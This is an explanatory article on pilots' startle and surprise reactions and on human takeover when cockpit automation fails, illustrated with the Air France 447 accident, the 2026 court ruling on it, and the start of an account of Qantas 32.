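# Startle, surprise and human takeover when automation fails in an emergency

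## What startle, surprise and human takeover mean

In a human takeover, a person assumes a task that an automated system was doing. In airliners, some cars and many industrial plants, automation does the routine work while a person supervises it and takes over when it fails or meets a situation outside its design. The person has to notice the need to take over, understand the situation and act within the time budget, which is the time between the failure and the last moment when a takeover can still prevent harm.

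Landman (2019), in *Managing startle and surprise in the cockpit*, observed that the situations automation cannot handle are typically unforeseen and complex, and that they may follow long periods of uneventful automated flight. A fault that disables the automation can also set off alarms and knock out other equipment, so the people who must take over often already have a lot to deal with. How they cope depends partly on startle and surprise, two reactions that people don't usually distinguish in everyday speech.

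Much of the research comes from aviation, where loss of control in flight was the largest category of fatal accidents among commercial jets between 2008 and 2017. Landman notes that in most of those cases, the pilots had some time and opportunity to respond once they knew they had a problem.

### The people and systems in a cockpit

An airliner normally has two pilots at the controls. One, called the pilot flying, controls the aircraft's path, either by hand or by entering settings into the automation. The other, called the pilot monitoring, watches the instruments and the pilot flying, and usually handles the radio and checklists.

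The autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold a heading or an altitude or to follow a programmed route. Autothrust adjusts engine power, usually to keep a target speed. Both work in modes, such as climbing to a chosen altitude or following a radio beam down to the runway, and the active mode determines how the aircraft behaves. Either system can disconnect because a pilot switches it off or because the data it depends on have become unreliable. The pilot flying then has to do its work by hand. On Airbus aircraft, a display called ECAM (Electronic Centralised Aircraft Monitor) shows system faults and lists the steps for handling them, so after a serious failure the crew may have to read a page of instructions while flying the aircraft.

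### Startle and surprise

Startle is a fast, involuntary physical and emotional reaction to a sudden, intense or threatening event, such as a pistol shot. The person blinks, tenses the muscles of the face and neck, stops what they were doing, and may feel fear or anger. Surprise is a slower, more cognitive reaction to an event that does not fit what the person expected and is hard to explain at once. The person breaks off the task and attends to the event to work out what it means. The absence of something expected can cause surprise, whereas startle normally needs a stimulus. Landman leaves open whether the jolt of suddenly realising that something is badly wrong is true startle or only a quick rise in stress.

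Startle and surprise can each occur without the other. In *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) had 26 professional pilots fly eight short scenarios in a moving simulator. In one, the weather report warned of thunderstorms, and lightning then struck the aircraft with a bright flash and loud thunder. In another, the main flight display silently went black at 600 feet, which posed no immediate danger because the pilots still had a backup display and a view outside. In questionnaires, the pilots rated the lightning relatively high on startle and relatively low on surprise, though not as low as the researchers had planned. They rated the blank display relatively low on startle and relatively high on surprise. A false warning of a stall (a loss of lift that occurs when a wing meets the air at too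 steep an angle) scored relatively high on both. The warning was loud and the control column shook, and nothing about the flight explained either.

In the startle reflex, facial muscles start to move about 14 milliseconds after the stimulus, according to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023). Chen and colleagues report that the whole reflex, from the blink to the raised shoulders and bent elbows, typically occurs within 100 milliseconds. Processing in the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and judgement, takes around 500 milliseconds, so the body reacts before the person has worked out whether the danger is real. The arousal subsides if it is a false alarm, but if the threat persists, a stress response builds in which the body releases adrenaline and later cortisol, and heart rate and breathing speed up.

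Estimates of how long startle disrupts performance depend on the task. In *Evaluating Startle, Surprise, and Distraction*, Talone, Rivera and colleagues (2015) estimate that startle disrupts gross movement for no more than one to three seconds and impairs thinking for up to 15 to 60 seconds. Diarra and colleagues estimate up to ten seconds for complex movements and 30 to 60 seconds for information processing. Both sets of figures rely on experiments from around 1970 and describe recovery from a single stimulus, not from an emergency in which the threat continues and stress can keep rising. Talone and colleagues doubt that the reflex itself often leads a pilot to make a catastrophic control input, except close to the ground, where the pilot may have only a second or two to respond.

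### How a surprising event becomes a loss of understanding

The longer-lasting damage is to the pilot's understanding of the situation. In 2017, Landman and four colleagues published a conceptual model of how this might happen, combining earlier theories of surprise and perception with research on startle and stress. The model is based on the idea of a frame, the mental picture of a situation that a person uses to interpret new information. Frames come from experience, and they include what the person expects to happen next and which actions are appropriate. A frame lets a skilled person see patterns where a novice sees separate facts. Expert chess players, for example, can memorise a position very quickly, provided that it makes sense as chess.

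In routine flight, the pilot repeatedly perceives information, judges what it means, acts, and perceives the result. The active frame guides every step, and each result that fits the frame strengthens it.

When an event doesn't fit the pilot's frame, a small mismatch may go unnoticed, since people easily miss faint signs of something they consider unlikely. A large enough mismatch surprises the pilot, who then has to appraise the event. Some appraisal is fast and automatic, as when a pilot hears a bang and senses a threat. A surprising event calls for slow appraisal, a deliberate effort to find out why the observation differs from what the pilot expected. The pilot may decide that the observation was mistaken and keep the frame, or accept the observation and add a detail to the frame. If the observation completely contradicts the frame, the pilot has to replace it with one that fits, which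 Landman and colleagues call reframing. People tend to put off reframing because it takes effort and they can usually find an explanation that requires a smaller change.

A startle can raise a pilot's stress within moments. Surprise raises it too, if the task suddenly becomes more demanding just as the pilot realises that the current frame is inadequate. Stress mobilises resources against a threat, but it also reduces working memory, makes it harder to switch between complex tasks, and draws attention away from goals towards whatever seems threatening. People under stress have trouble seeing how pieces of information relate to each other, and they strongly prefer familiar and simple solutions. Slow appraisal and reframing rely on the abilities that stress weakens, so reframing becomes harder just when the pilot needs it. A pilot who has lost the old frame and found no new one is even worse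 off, because individual readings stop meaning much and the pilot reacts to them one at a time. Landman interprets the loss of Air France 447 over the Atlantic in 2009 as a downward spiral of failed reframing and high stress.

Reframing went wrong in more ordinary ways in two other cases. On Flash Airlines Flight 604 in 2004, the captain had begun a long climbing turn to the left, but the aircraft then rolled to the right too slowly for the inner ear to detect. When the first officer said they were turning right, the captain was audibly surprised and seemed to accept that something was wrong. He then rolled the aircraft further to the right, and the crew lost control. Landman's interpretation is that he was still using the frame of a left turn to read the instruments, though not all the investigating parties have ruled out other causes.

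The other case ended safely. In 2013 a Boeing 737 approaching Brisbane began to climb unexpectedly because the crew had accidentally selected the wrong autopilot mode. They noticed quickly and disconnected the autopilot. Later the aircraft began to bank to the left, because the rudder was slightly deflected and the autopilot was no longer correcting for this. The crew blamed the autopilot again, because the explanation that had worked a few minutes before came to mind most easily. They took 80 seconds to realise that the autopilot was not engaged.

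Landman and colleagues chose cases that seemed to demonstrate parts of the model, so the cases illustrate it but cannot test it. Readers of an accident report can also only infer what frame a pilot had in mind. The model still matters in practice because startle and surprise call for different remedies. If startle does most of the harm, the natural remedies are relaxation techniques and perhaps repeated exposure. If surprise does, pilots need practice in making sense of situations that seem inexplicable. Landman began the project in 2015 thinking that startle was the main issue, but moved towards surprise as the work went on. Which of the two does more harm is still an open question. In the simulator study by Chen and colleagues, higher startle was associated with slower responses on a side task, but surprise was not once the analysis adjusted for startle and for differences between scenarios.

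### How often each occurs in flight

Incident reports suggest that surprise is more common than startle. Rivera, Talone and colleagues (2014) found this in *Startle And Surprise On The Flight Deck*, which examined the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a NASA database of voluntary reports. Diarra and colleagues give the counts as 902 reports of surprise and 134 of startle between 1994 and 2013, or nearly seven to one. Only 37% of the startle reports involved an intense stimulus such as a loud noise, so many of the people who wrote "startled" may have meant "surprised". The true gap would then be wider.

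Talone and colleagues followed this up with a simple word search over the same twenty years, adding the accident database of the US National Transportation Safety Board. They found 1,762 reports that mentioned surprise, 185 that mentioned startle and 2,826 that mentioned distraction. They think startling events such as bird strikes do harm mostly through the surprise and distraction that follow. The ratios are rough, because the search also picked up reports about air traffic controllers and cabin crew, and it missed events that nobody reported. Surprise still seems to be more common than startle, but this doesn't show that it is more dangerous. Most surprises in flight have no consequences, and many arise from routine procedures in an unusual setting, such as when debris temporarily closes a runway.

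A newer study, *Human Factors Associated with Startle and Surprise Events in Aviation*, searched 38,655 reports from 2012 to 2022 by keyword and found startle or surprise language in 2,642 of them, or 6.8%. It does not separate the two reactions. The odds that a report cited workload were 1.6 times as high among the flagged reports as among the rest, and the odds that it cited fatigue were 1.86 times as high. Loss of aircraft control was 2.4 times as prevalent. These associations are limited to what people chose to write down. They are consistent with workload and surprise making each other worse, but they don't show which came first.

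### Automation surprise

Automation surprise is the surprise people feel when an automated system does something they did not expect or cannot explain. David Woods and Nadine Sarter studied it through simulator sessions, pilot surveys and incident reports. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) sums up pilots' experience of it in questions such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?"

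The problem begins before the crew notices it, when a pilot selects the wrong mode or the system changes mode by itself because of its internal logic and the conditions its sensors detect. From then on, the automation is set to do something different from what the crew expects. Crews generally discovered this when the aircraft flew past the point where it should have begun to descend, or went through its target altitude without levelling off, rather than from the displays that show the automation's status. By then they had already used part of the time budget.

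Woods and Sarter found that such surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide: the system acts without an instruction from the crew immediately beforehand, the crew has gaps in its knowledge of how the system works, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. They also described an "escalation principle", which is that the worse the trouble or the faster the pace, the more monitoring, communication and thinking the crew has to do. If the automation is awkward to use, it adds work when the crew is already busiest. A pilot in this position has to form a new picture of the aircraft and of the automation at the same time, which was the difficulty near Brisbane.

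Most of these breakdowns have no consequences, because experienced crews catch them or have learned to work around the awkward features. Woods and Sarter saw the rest as failures of coordination between the crew and the machine, which better training and better design could both reduce. They objected to sorting these failures into "human error" and "over-automation".

### What automation leaves for people to do

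Fifteen years earlier, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that such difficulties follow from how designers divide up the work. She wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate as much as possible and leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate. These tasks include watching the automation and taking over when it fails, which is the rarest and hardest part of the job.

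Automation also removes the practice an operator would need to take over. Physical skills decline without use, so a formerly experienced operator may overcorrect like a beginner and then be unable to tell whether the process is faulty or the correction was clumsy. Knowledge of how the process works develops only through use, and people retrieve it less efficiently when they seldom need it. Watching the automation is no substitute for practice, and Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening.

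Bainbridge also pointed to the operator's knowledge of what the process is doing right now. An operator in manual control keeps in mind a set of predictions and decisions about the plant, which takes time to build up. She noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who has lost track of the process because automation was running it is out of the loop, and has to take over without that preparation. Automation can make this worse by compensating for a developing fault, which can hide the trend until it is beyond control. The autopilot near Brisbane hid the deflected rudder in much the same way.

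A takeover usually means that something is already wrong, so Bainbridge concluded that the operator should then be more skilled than usual and have a lighter workload. But automation tends to erode the operator's skill, and an emergency adds to the workload. Her paper is a short argument supported by a handful of studies, and researchers have since tested parts of it directly.

Her recommendations depended on the time available. If a process can safely run on for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a manual response is feasible. For somewhat faster failures, operators can buy time with responses practised until automatic, which requires frequent sessions on a realistic simulator and a good idea of which failures to expect. She did not think a human takeover could work for failures that unfold within a few seconds. These need a reliable automated response, whatever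 it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

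## Air France 447, when the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic

On 1 June 2009, Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The autopilot had disconnected four minutes and 23 seconds earlier, but the pilots could not use most of that time. The aircraft exceeded its flight limits in less than a minute, and after about two minutes it was doubtful that anyone could have saved it. On Bainbridge's scale of available time, the accident therefore lies between failures that unfold within seconds and those that leave several minutes.

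The fullest account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's civil aviation safety investigator. Search teams took 23 months to recover the flight recorders from the seabed, 3,900 metres down. The recorders held 1,300 measurements and two hours of cockpit sound, but not the airspeed displayed to the pilot who was flying, and the cockpit had no camera. Investigators could reconstruct much of what he saw but had to infer what he was thinking.

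When the automation failed on Air France 447, the engines were working normally and the turbulence was light. The failure itself started the emergency. The accident is therefore direct evidence about pilots surprised by a failure in cruise, but only indirect evidence about people who lose their automation while already dealing with an emergency.

### The crew before the failure

On a flight this long, three pilots share the two seats so that each can rest. The captain, who had nearly 11,000 flying hours, left the cockpit at about 02:02. The pilot flying, in the right-hand seat, was a 32-year-old copilot with 2,936 hours, 807 of them on this type of aircraft. The pilot monitoring, in the left-hand seat, was a 37-year-old copilot who had more than twice as many hours and also held a management post at the airline's operations centre. The captain had implied that the younger copilot would stand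 in for him, but did not say so with both copilots present.

The route crossed a belt of storms near the equator. The pilot flying had raised this several times and wanted to climb above the cloud, and the BEA heard some anxiety in his insistence. The captain, who seemed to regard the crossing as normal, gave no clear instruction. At about 02:08 the two copilots turned 12 degrees left, probably to avoid weather on the radar, and slowed slightly. Nobody mentioned that ice crystals might disturb the airspeed readings, although pilots had access to information about earlier incidents.

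### Airspeed, stall protection and the flight director

An airliner measures its speed with Pitot probes, small tubes that face the oncoming air. A computer calculates the speed from the difference between the pressure in the tubes and the pressure of the surrounding air. Heaters keep the tubes clear, but in some high clouds ice crystals collect inside faster than the heaters can melt them. The measured pressure then drops, and so does the calculated speed. The blockage usually clears by itself after a minute or two.

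The A330 has three probes, which supply three independent computers, so one bad reading still leaves two good ones. On this flight, ice probably blocked all three probes within a few seconds. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because a single event disables several safeguards at once.

The flight-control computers had no reliable airspeed, so they switched from normal law to alternate law. A control law is the set of rules the computers use to turn a pilot's side-stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Normal law protects the aircraft from a stall. Lift increases with the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, but only up to a limit. Beyond that limit the wing stalls, meaning that the airflow separates from it and lift falls. The aircraft then sinks, so the air meets the wing from further below, and the angle can stay large even at full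 engine power. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

Under normal law the computers keep the angle of attack below the stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. Alternate law removes this protection and leaves only a warning, a synthetic voice calling "Stall, stall" followed by a cricket sound. A light also comes on, but it comes on in many other emergencies too. In cruise the angle of attack is normally only about 1.5 degrees below the level that sets off the warning, and no instrument showed the pilots the angle of attack.

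Alternate law also changed how the aircraft handled. The stick now moved the roll control surfaces directly, so the pilot flying had to correct every roll disturbance himself. The pitch response stayed close to normal, and the aircraft would have held its path with hardly any input. He had to treat the two axes differently, at an altitude where neither copilot had trained to fly by hand.

The flight director is a pair of green crossbars on each pilot's main display. The bars show how far to raise or lower the nose, and how far to bank, to follow the path the crew has selected. They disappear when the computers reject too many speed readings, and they return automatically once two readings agree.

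### From disconnection to impact

At 02:10:05 the autopilot disconnected with a loud alarm, and autothrust followed a few seconds later. The pilot flying called, "I have the controls." A gust had rolled the aircraft 8.4 degrees to the right in two seconds. He countered by moving the stick from side to side, close to its limits, and he also pulled back. The stall warning sounded briefly twice. At 02:10:16 the pilot monitoring announced that they had lost the speeds, and he began to read out the ECAM messages in no clear order.

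Within ten seconds the nose was 11 degrees above the horizon. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute, a rate an airliner at that height can reach only by losing speed. When the left-hand display recovered at about 02:10:36, it showed 223 knots, about 50 knots less than before the climb. By then the pilot monitoring had noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. The pilot flying agreed and lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.

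The pilot monitoring began calling the captain at 02:10:50. One second later, 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot flying set maximum thrust and pulled the nose up again. Within seconds the aircraft was probably shaking with buffet, the vibration caused by disturbed airflow over a stalling wing. It reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall, while the pilot flying kept pulling back. Neither copilot mentioned the warning or the vibration.

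At 02:11:37 the pilot monitoring took over the controls, but his colleague took them back almost at once without a word. The captain returned at about 02:11:42, and within seconds the stall warning, which had sounded for 54 seconds, stopped. The aircraft was passing 35,000 feet and falling at about 10,000 feet per minute, although its nose pointed about 15 degrees above the horizon and its engines were near full power. Its angle of attack was above 40 degrees. The copilots told the captain that they had lost control and did not understand why. He did not identify the stall either. The recordings end at 02:14:28, with the nose still 16 degrees up.

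The original fault made the left-hand speed display wrong for 29 seconds and the right-hand one wrong for at most 61 seconds. All the displayed speeds agreed again about 15 seconds after the continuous warning began, more than half a minute before the captain came back. They became invalid again only because the stall disturbed the measurements.

### The first pull and the climb that followed

The BEA explained the pilot's first inputs separately from the rest of the climb. It attributed their excessive size to startle and emotional shock when the autopilot disconnected, made worse by the lack of practice at high altitude and the unfamiliar control law. But the pilot also had some reason to pull back. The nose had dropped by two degrees just before the disconnection, and the false speed reading had lowered the altitude on his display by about 300 feet. He may have been trying to regain height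 that the aircraft had never lost, in which case startle would explain only how hard he pulled.

In *Startle Effect*, Jackman (2012) described a second case that makes the startle explanation more plausible. In 2011 a gust set off the overspeed alarm on an Airbus A340 flying from Caracas to Paris. The pilot who was not flying disengaged the autopilot and pulled his stick back for six seconds, by as much as three-quarters of its travel. He later said he did not remember doing so. The investigators thought these inputs, too, were probably reflexes. The case suggests that a startled pilot can disturb the flight path without knowing it, though this evidence rests on one man's memory of a stressful moment.

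The BEA found it much harder to explain why the pilot of Air France 447 kept the nose up. It offered several possibilities without ranking them:

- The crew's attention may have been on the roll, the speed or the ECAM messages.
- The pilot may have been carrying out, more or less consciously, the climb he had wanted before the failure.
- He may have been drawn towards clear sky, since the aircraft was flying at the edge of the cloud layer.
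- Trying to make sense of the situation may have left him too little attention for flying.
- Turbulence may have masked the effect of his inputs.

The investigators ruled out, with reasonable certainty, that the pilot flying was seated awkwardly. They also simulated the flight without any input from him. The aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude would have changed little, so the best immediate response in pitch was to do almost nothing.

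Later he may have feared that the aircraft was flying too fast. He reduced thrust a few seconds before the continuous stall warning began. Fifty-one seconds into the warning, he said he had the impression that they "have speed", then set the engines to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. Several things could have supported this belief. As the blocked probe cleared, the measured speed rose suddenly, so an arrow on his display indicated acceleration. The ECAM gave a maximum speed but no minimum. Pilots' theoretical training also linked buffet to excessive speed as well as to stalls, although on the A330 it occurs only near a stall.

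A pilot who fears overspeed reduces thrust and raises the nose, but recovering from a stall requires lowering it. The recordings show maximum thrust at one moment, idle at another, and the nose up most of the time. The pilot never said what he was trying to do, so the explanation that he feared overspeed is an inference, though it fits Landman's reading of the accident as a case of failed reframing.

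Estimates of how long startle impairs thinking go up to about a minute, so it could still have affected the pilot when the continuous warning began. It is a much less convincing explanation for his nose-up inputs two or three minutes after the autopilot disconnected, when the danger itself was enough to keep his stress high.

### How the cockpit systems hindered diagnosis

Airline pilots learn to stabilise the aircraft and then read the ECAM to find out what has failed. On this flight, the ECAM listed the loss of the autopilot, the loss of autothrust and the change to alternate law, but no message identified the cause. One of the monitoring functions that had triggered the change of law is designed specifically to detect blocked probes, but the ECAM did not display its result in a form the crew could use.

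The display had room for only seven lines, and the messages changed rapidly as new faults took priority. The pilot monitoring could easily have concluded that many things had gone wrong when the aircraft had lost only its airspeed readings. He turned on the wing anti-icing, so he may have suspected ice. Trying to help, he also switched his colleague's display to another source of air data just before the original source recovered, which prolonged the false reading.

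Sounds in the cockpit also made the problem harder to diagnose. An altitude alert, which pilots call the C-chord, sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the continuous stall warning. At 02:10:47 one of the pilots pressed the illuminated Master Caution button, possibly to silence the alert. The button that would have silenced it was right beside Master Caution but was not lit. The BEA cited studies in which people with a heavy visual workload failed to notice sounds that conflicted with what they saw. Both copilots may have heard the stall warning without registering it.

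The flight director did harm because its crossbars reappeared several times after vanishing. They first returned at 02:10:17, still guiding the pilot towards the cruise altitude, but when they returned again at 02:10:26, the underlying mode had changed to holding a rate of climb. The target was 6,000 feet per minute for the next ten seconds, and 1,400 from 02:10:47. The new mode appeared only in small text at the top of the display, and neither pilot read it out. Four seconds before the continuous stall warning, the bars began to indicate a slightly higher nose position. The pilot flying kept the aircraft close to them, perhaps believing that they would take him back to cruise altitude. Their return could have made them seem more trustworthy, since it implied that the data behind them were valid again.

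The stall warning became misleading once the stall was deep. The sensors that measure the angle of attack need a reasonable flow of air, so to prevent false alarms, the computers treat their readings as invalid when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots. As a result, the warning stopped in the worst part of the stall. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he seems to have responded by pulling back, and the warning stopped. The intermittent alarm made the situation harder to interpret for the captain, who had missed the start of the emergency. The BEA thought that by this stage it was doubtless already too late to recover.

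### What other crews did when they lost airspeed

The safety model for the A330 assumed that a crew that lost its airspeed readings would first control the flight path, then identify the problem and find the right procedure. If the crew thought the flight was in danger, it was to perform an emergency manoeuvre from memory by disconnecting the remaining automatic systems and setting a known combination of pitch and thrust. With suitable pitch and thrust, an A330 flies at a safe speed even if the crew has no airspeed reading. If a stall warning sounded, the model assumed that the pilots would recognise it and react within a few seconds.

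The BEA compared the accident with 13 earlier losses of airspeed readings in cruise on A330s and the closely related A340. The autopilot disconnected in all 13. The BEA found no sign in the recordings or the pilots' reports that any crew had carried out the memorised manoeuvre or the longer procedure. Four crews did not identify the problem as unreliable airspeed. The investigators also studied crews' accounts of 17 similar events. Some pilots said that so many warnings made it hard to choose a procedure. The French title of the unreliable airspeed procedure refers to "doubtful" airspeed, and some pilots did not apply it because they had no doubt that the speeds were wrong.

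The stall warning sounded in nine of the 13 events. Turbulence explained most of these warnings, since the margin in alternate law is so small, and only one followed a distinct control input. Almost all the crews that heard the warning found it surprising and irrelevant. Even so, all 13 aircraft stayed within their flight limits, and every crew got its autopilot and autothrust back. Five crews deliberately descended after a stall warning, one of them by 3,500 feet. Otherwise, altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet.

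Disbelieving a brief stall warning did little harm on these flights because the pilots had kept a normal cruise attitude or descended. The crew of Air France 447 also disbelieved the first warnings, but they had already pulled the aircraft into a steep climb. The comparison suggests that steady flying, rather than a correct diagnosis, saved the other flights. However, the sample is small and leaves out events that no crew reported clearly enough to investigate.

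A fourteenth case resembled the accident more closely. In November 2003 ice blocked at least two probes on an A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM, and both pilots pulled back on their sticks when the autopilot disconnected, one of them all the way. The nose rose by eight degrees and the stall warning sounded several times. This crew responded by pushing the nose down so hard that the forces on board went from almost twice normal gravity to slightly below zero. The episode lasted four minutes, but altitude changed by less than 600 feet. The BEA cited the case as another example of startle. If that is right, a violent first reaction does not by itself determine the outcome, since these pilots still acted on the stall warning and lowered the nose.

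### Why the risk looked controlled

Before the accident, Air France, Airbus and the aviation authorities had exchanged a lot of information about blocked probes. They concentrated on making the blockages rarer. Air France began fitting a newer type of probe on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash. The European Aviation Safety Agency had studied the problem and confirmed that it was serious, but decided not to make the replacement compulsory.

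They considered the remaining risk acceptable because a procedure existed and no aircraft had strayed far from its flight path in the known events. According to the BEA, this reasoning kept them from examining how often crews failed to use the procedure. Each safe landing appeared to confirm that the risk was under control, even though the written procedure had not contributed to the outcome.

Training gave a similar false assurance. All three pilots of Air France 447 had practised a loss of airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season. In that exercise the speeds disagreed but there were no ECAM messages, which arrived in quick succession on the real flight. Crews had also practised the emergency manoeuvre at low altitude and tended to associate it with the danger of hitting the ground, so a pilot at 35,000 feet could reasonably think it did not apply.

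The BEA described the result as a "common failure mode" of the safety model. The model treated control of the aircraft, diagnosis and the procedure as successive defences, but each depended on the one before. A surprise that destroyed the pilots' understanding of the situation could therefore remove all three at once, much as one cloud had blocked three independent probes. The same kind of assumption about how quickly pilots would respond later mattered in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

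### Startle, training, design and teamwork

Startle is a good explanation for why the aircraft left its flight path. Nobody measured startle in the pilots, but the size and speed of the first control inputs are consistent with it, as are the TAM and A340 cases. Startle explains less about why the crew did not recover, because the pilots had several chances to correct the climb before the aircraft stalled.

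Gaps in training explain much of that second failure. The copilots had met stalls only in their basic training and in one or two early simulator sessions, at about 10,000 feet, when they knew the warning was coming and had prepared their response. They had not learned how little margin an aircraft has in cruise, or how quickly it loses speed in a steep climb at that altitude. A recognised weakness of simulators made this worse, since pilots who know what is about to fail are unlikely to be startled. The investigators recommended that pilots regularly practise recognising stalls and recovering from them by hand, including at high altitude.

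Poor design reduced the chance that even a well-trained crew would understand the situation. A message naming the airspeed fault would have pointed the crew to the procedure. An angle-of-attack indicator might have shown them that the stall warning was real, and the BEA asked European and American regulators to consider requiring one. But crews in the earlier events had coped with the same confusing signals, so design alone cannot explain why this flight ended differently.

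Teamwork was part of the problem. The pilot monitoring saw the climb and called for a descent, and the BEA judged that his instructions, though imprecise, were enough for the short term. But he gave no target pitch angle or altitude, and when the nose came down a little he went back to the fault messages. He also could not easily see what his colleague was doing with the controls, because the two side-sticks are separate, and the pilot flying never said what he was trying to do. The pilot monitoring, who was more experienced, had gradually taken the lead, but nobody had formally put him in charge. When he lost confidence in his diagnosis, he concentrated on calling the captain, who arrived not knowing what had happened in the previous minute and a half.

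These causes worked in sequence, and a single accident cannot show how much each contributed. Startle and a false altitude reading probably started the climb, and poor preparation, confusing signals and a breakdown in cooperation probably kept the crew from ending it. The BEA considered surprise at the disconnection natural for any crew and thought other crews might well have ignored the first stall warnings. But it did not claim that other crews would have kept the nose up, and none of the 13 comparison flights shows pilots doing so.

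### The manslaughter case

In 2023 a Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter. It found that they had made mistakes, but that nobody had proved the mistakes caused the crash. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies. It called them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each €225,000, the maximum, according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said that the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted.

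The appeal court faulted Air France for not training its pilots for blocked probes and not adequately informing its crews (Newsit, *Ένοχες οι εταιρείες Air France και Airbus για το δυστύχημα του 2009*). It found that Airbus had underestimated the seriousness of the probe failures and had not done what was needed to warn airlines urgently. Both companies deny this. An earlier Associated Press investigation found that Airbus had known of problems with this type of probe since at least 2002 (Newsday, 2026).

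Airbus (2026) objected that the judgment contradicted the 2023 acquittal, the investigating judges' 2019 decision to dismiss the case and the public prosecutors' submissions. The prosecutors had asked for an acquittal at the first trial but for a conviction at the second. Air France said it regretted the ruling and pointed out, as Newsday reported, that earlier decisions had dismissed its criminal liability.

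Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) contrasted the court's wider chain of causes with an accident report that focused mainly on the pilots. The contrast is real but easy to overstate. Most of the events in the BEA's summary of the accident are things the crew did or failed to do, but the BEA explained them partly by missing training, unclear displays and the industry's failure to learn from earlier flights. Its investigations also do not apportion blame. The court had to decide whether the companies' failings legally caused the deaths, a separate question from how much startle affected the pilots.

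Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, which reviews points of law. A lawyer for the families told Reuters that a third full trial is possible if the court faults the judgment. No decision from the court had appeared by early October 2026.

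## Qantas 32, an A380 crew with failing systems and time to work

On 4 November 2010, seventeen months after the loss of Air France 447, Qantas 32 took off from Singapore for Sydney with 469 people on board. About four minutes later, one of the Airbus A380's four engines burst, and the debris disabled or damaged many of the aircraft's systems. The crew landed back at Singapore an hour and three-quarters after the burst, and no one on board was injured. They had far more time than the crew of Air France 447 and knew within a minute or so which engine was in trouble, but working out what else had failed was harder.

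Most of the evidence comes from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013). The cockpit voice recorder stored only the latest two hours, and it ran for more than two hours after landing because the crew could not shut down one engine, so it overwrote everything the pilots said before the final descent. Investigators rebuilt the earlier part of the flight from flight data, a log of the pages shown on the cockpit displays and the crew's memories. These sources are good evidence of what the pilots did and when, but they give little idea of how startled anyone was.

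### What failed and what kept working

Oil leaked from a cracked pipe in the No. 2 engine, the inner one on the left wing. The oil caught fire, and the heat separated a turbine disc from its shaft. The disc then sped up until it burst. One large fragment went through the left wing and a fuel tank inside it, and a smaller one went through the underside of the fuselage. The debris damaged about 650 wires. Some of those under the fuselage were backups for wires in the wing, so fragments on two different paths cut both the main connection and its backup. Like the ice on Air France 447, this was a common-cause failure. The damage was worse than designers had planned for under the regulators' guidance.

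The aircraft lost its slats (surfaces along the front of the wing that add lift at low speed), part of its braking and its ability to dump fuel. Fuel was also streaming from the left wing. The automation was only partly disabled:

| Function | After the burst | Effect on the crew's work |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Worked until the final approach | Nobody had to fly by hand while the crew dealt with the failures |
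| Autothrust | Stopped working | The captain had to set engine power himself |
| Stall protection | Lost the function that applies full power automatically, but kept its warnings | The captain had to add power if the aircraft became too slow |
| ECAM | Worked, but many of the wires that fed it information were cut | The crew had to judge which messages to believe |
| Fuel management | Lost most of its ability to move fuel between tanks | The crew had to decide which transfers to risk |
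| Landing calculator | Worked, but gave no result at first | The crew had to find out why |

### The first minutes

The pilots heard two loud bangs, almost together, as the aircraft climbed through about 7,000 feet. The captain, Richard de Crespigny, immediately selected the modes that hold the current altitude and heading, and the aircraft levelled off. He expected autothrust to reduce power, because an aircraft that levels off at climb power will accelerate. Autothrust was no longer active, so he pulled the thrust levers back himself. This was a small but complete takeover, in which he knew what the automation should do, noticed that it had not done it, and knew how to do it by hand.

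The captain kept control of the aircraft and told the first officer to start the ECAM procedures. Forty-nine seconds after the burst, the crew made an urgency call to air traffic control.

The first procedure, for an overheating turbine, required the crew to set the engine to idle and watch it for 30 seconds. During the wait, a fire warning appeared for a second or two and vanished, and the 30 seconds started again. The crew decided to shut the engine down. They fired the first of its two fire extinguisher bottles but got no confirmation that it had discharged. They repeated the procedure, again without confirmation, and tried the second bottle twice with the same result.

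An inspection after the flight found that one bottle had discharged. The damaged wiring had stopped the other from firing and had also disabled the indication for both. The pilots had no way of knowing this from the cockpit. They could have spent a long time trying to find out, but they went on to the next step.

### An alert flood

By now the crew faced an alert flood, more warnings and messages than they could read, rank and act on in the time they had. As on Air France 447, urgent ECAM messages could push others off the screen. They could also interrupt a procedure the crew had already started. On Qantas 32, nearly all the warnings disappeared about 20 seconds after the burst and returned 27 seconds later. A reset in one fuel procedure brought back procedures the crew had already completed.

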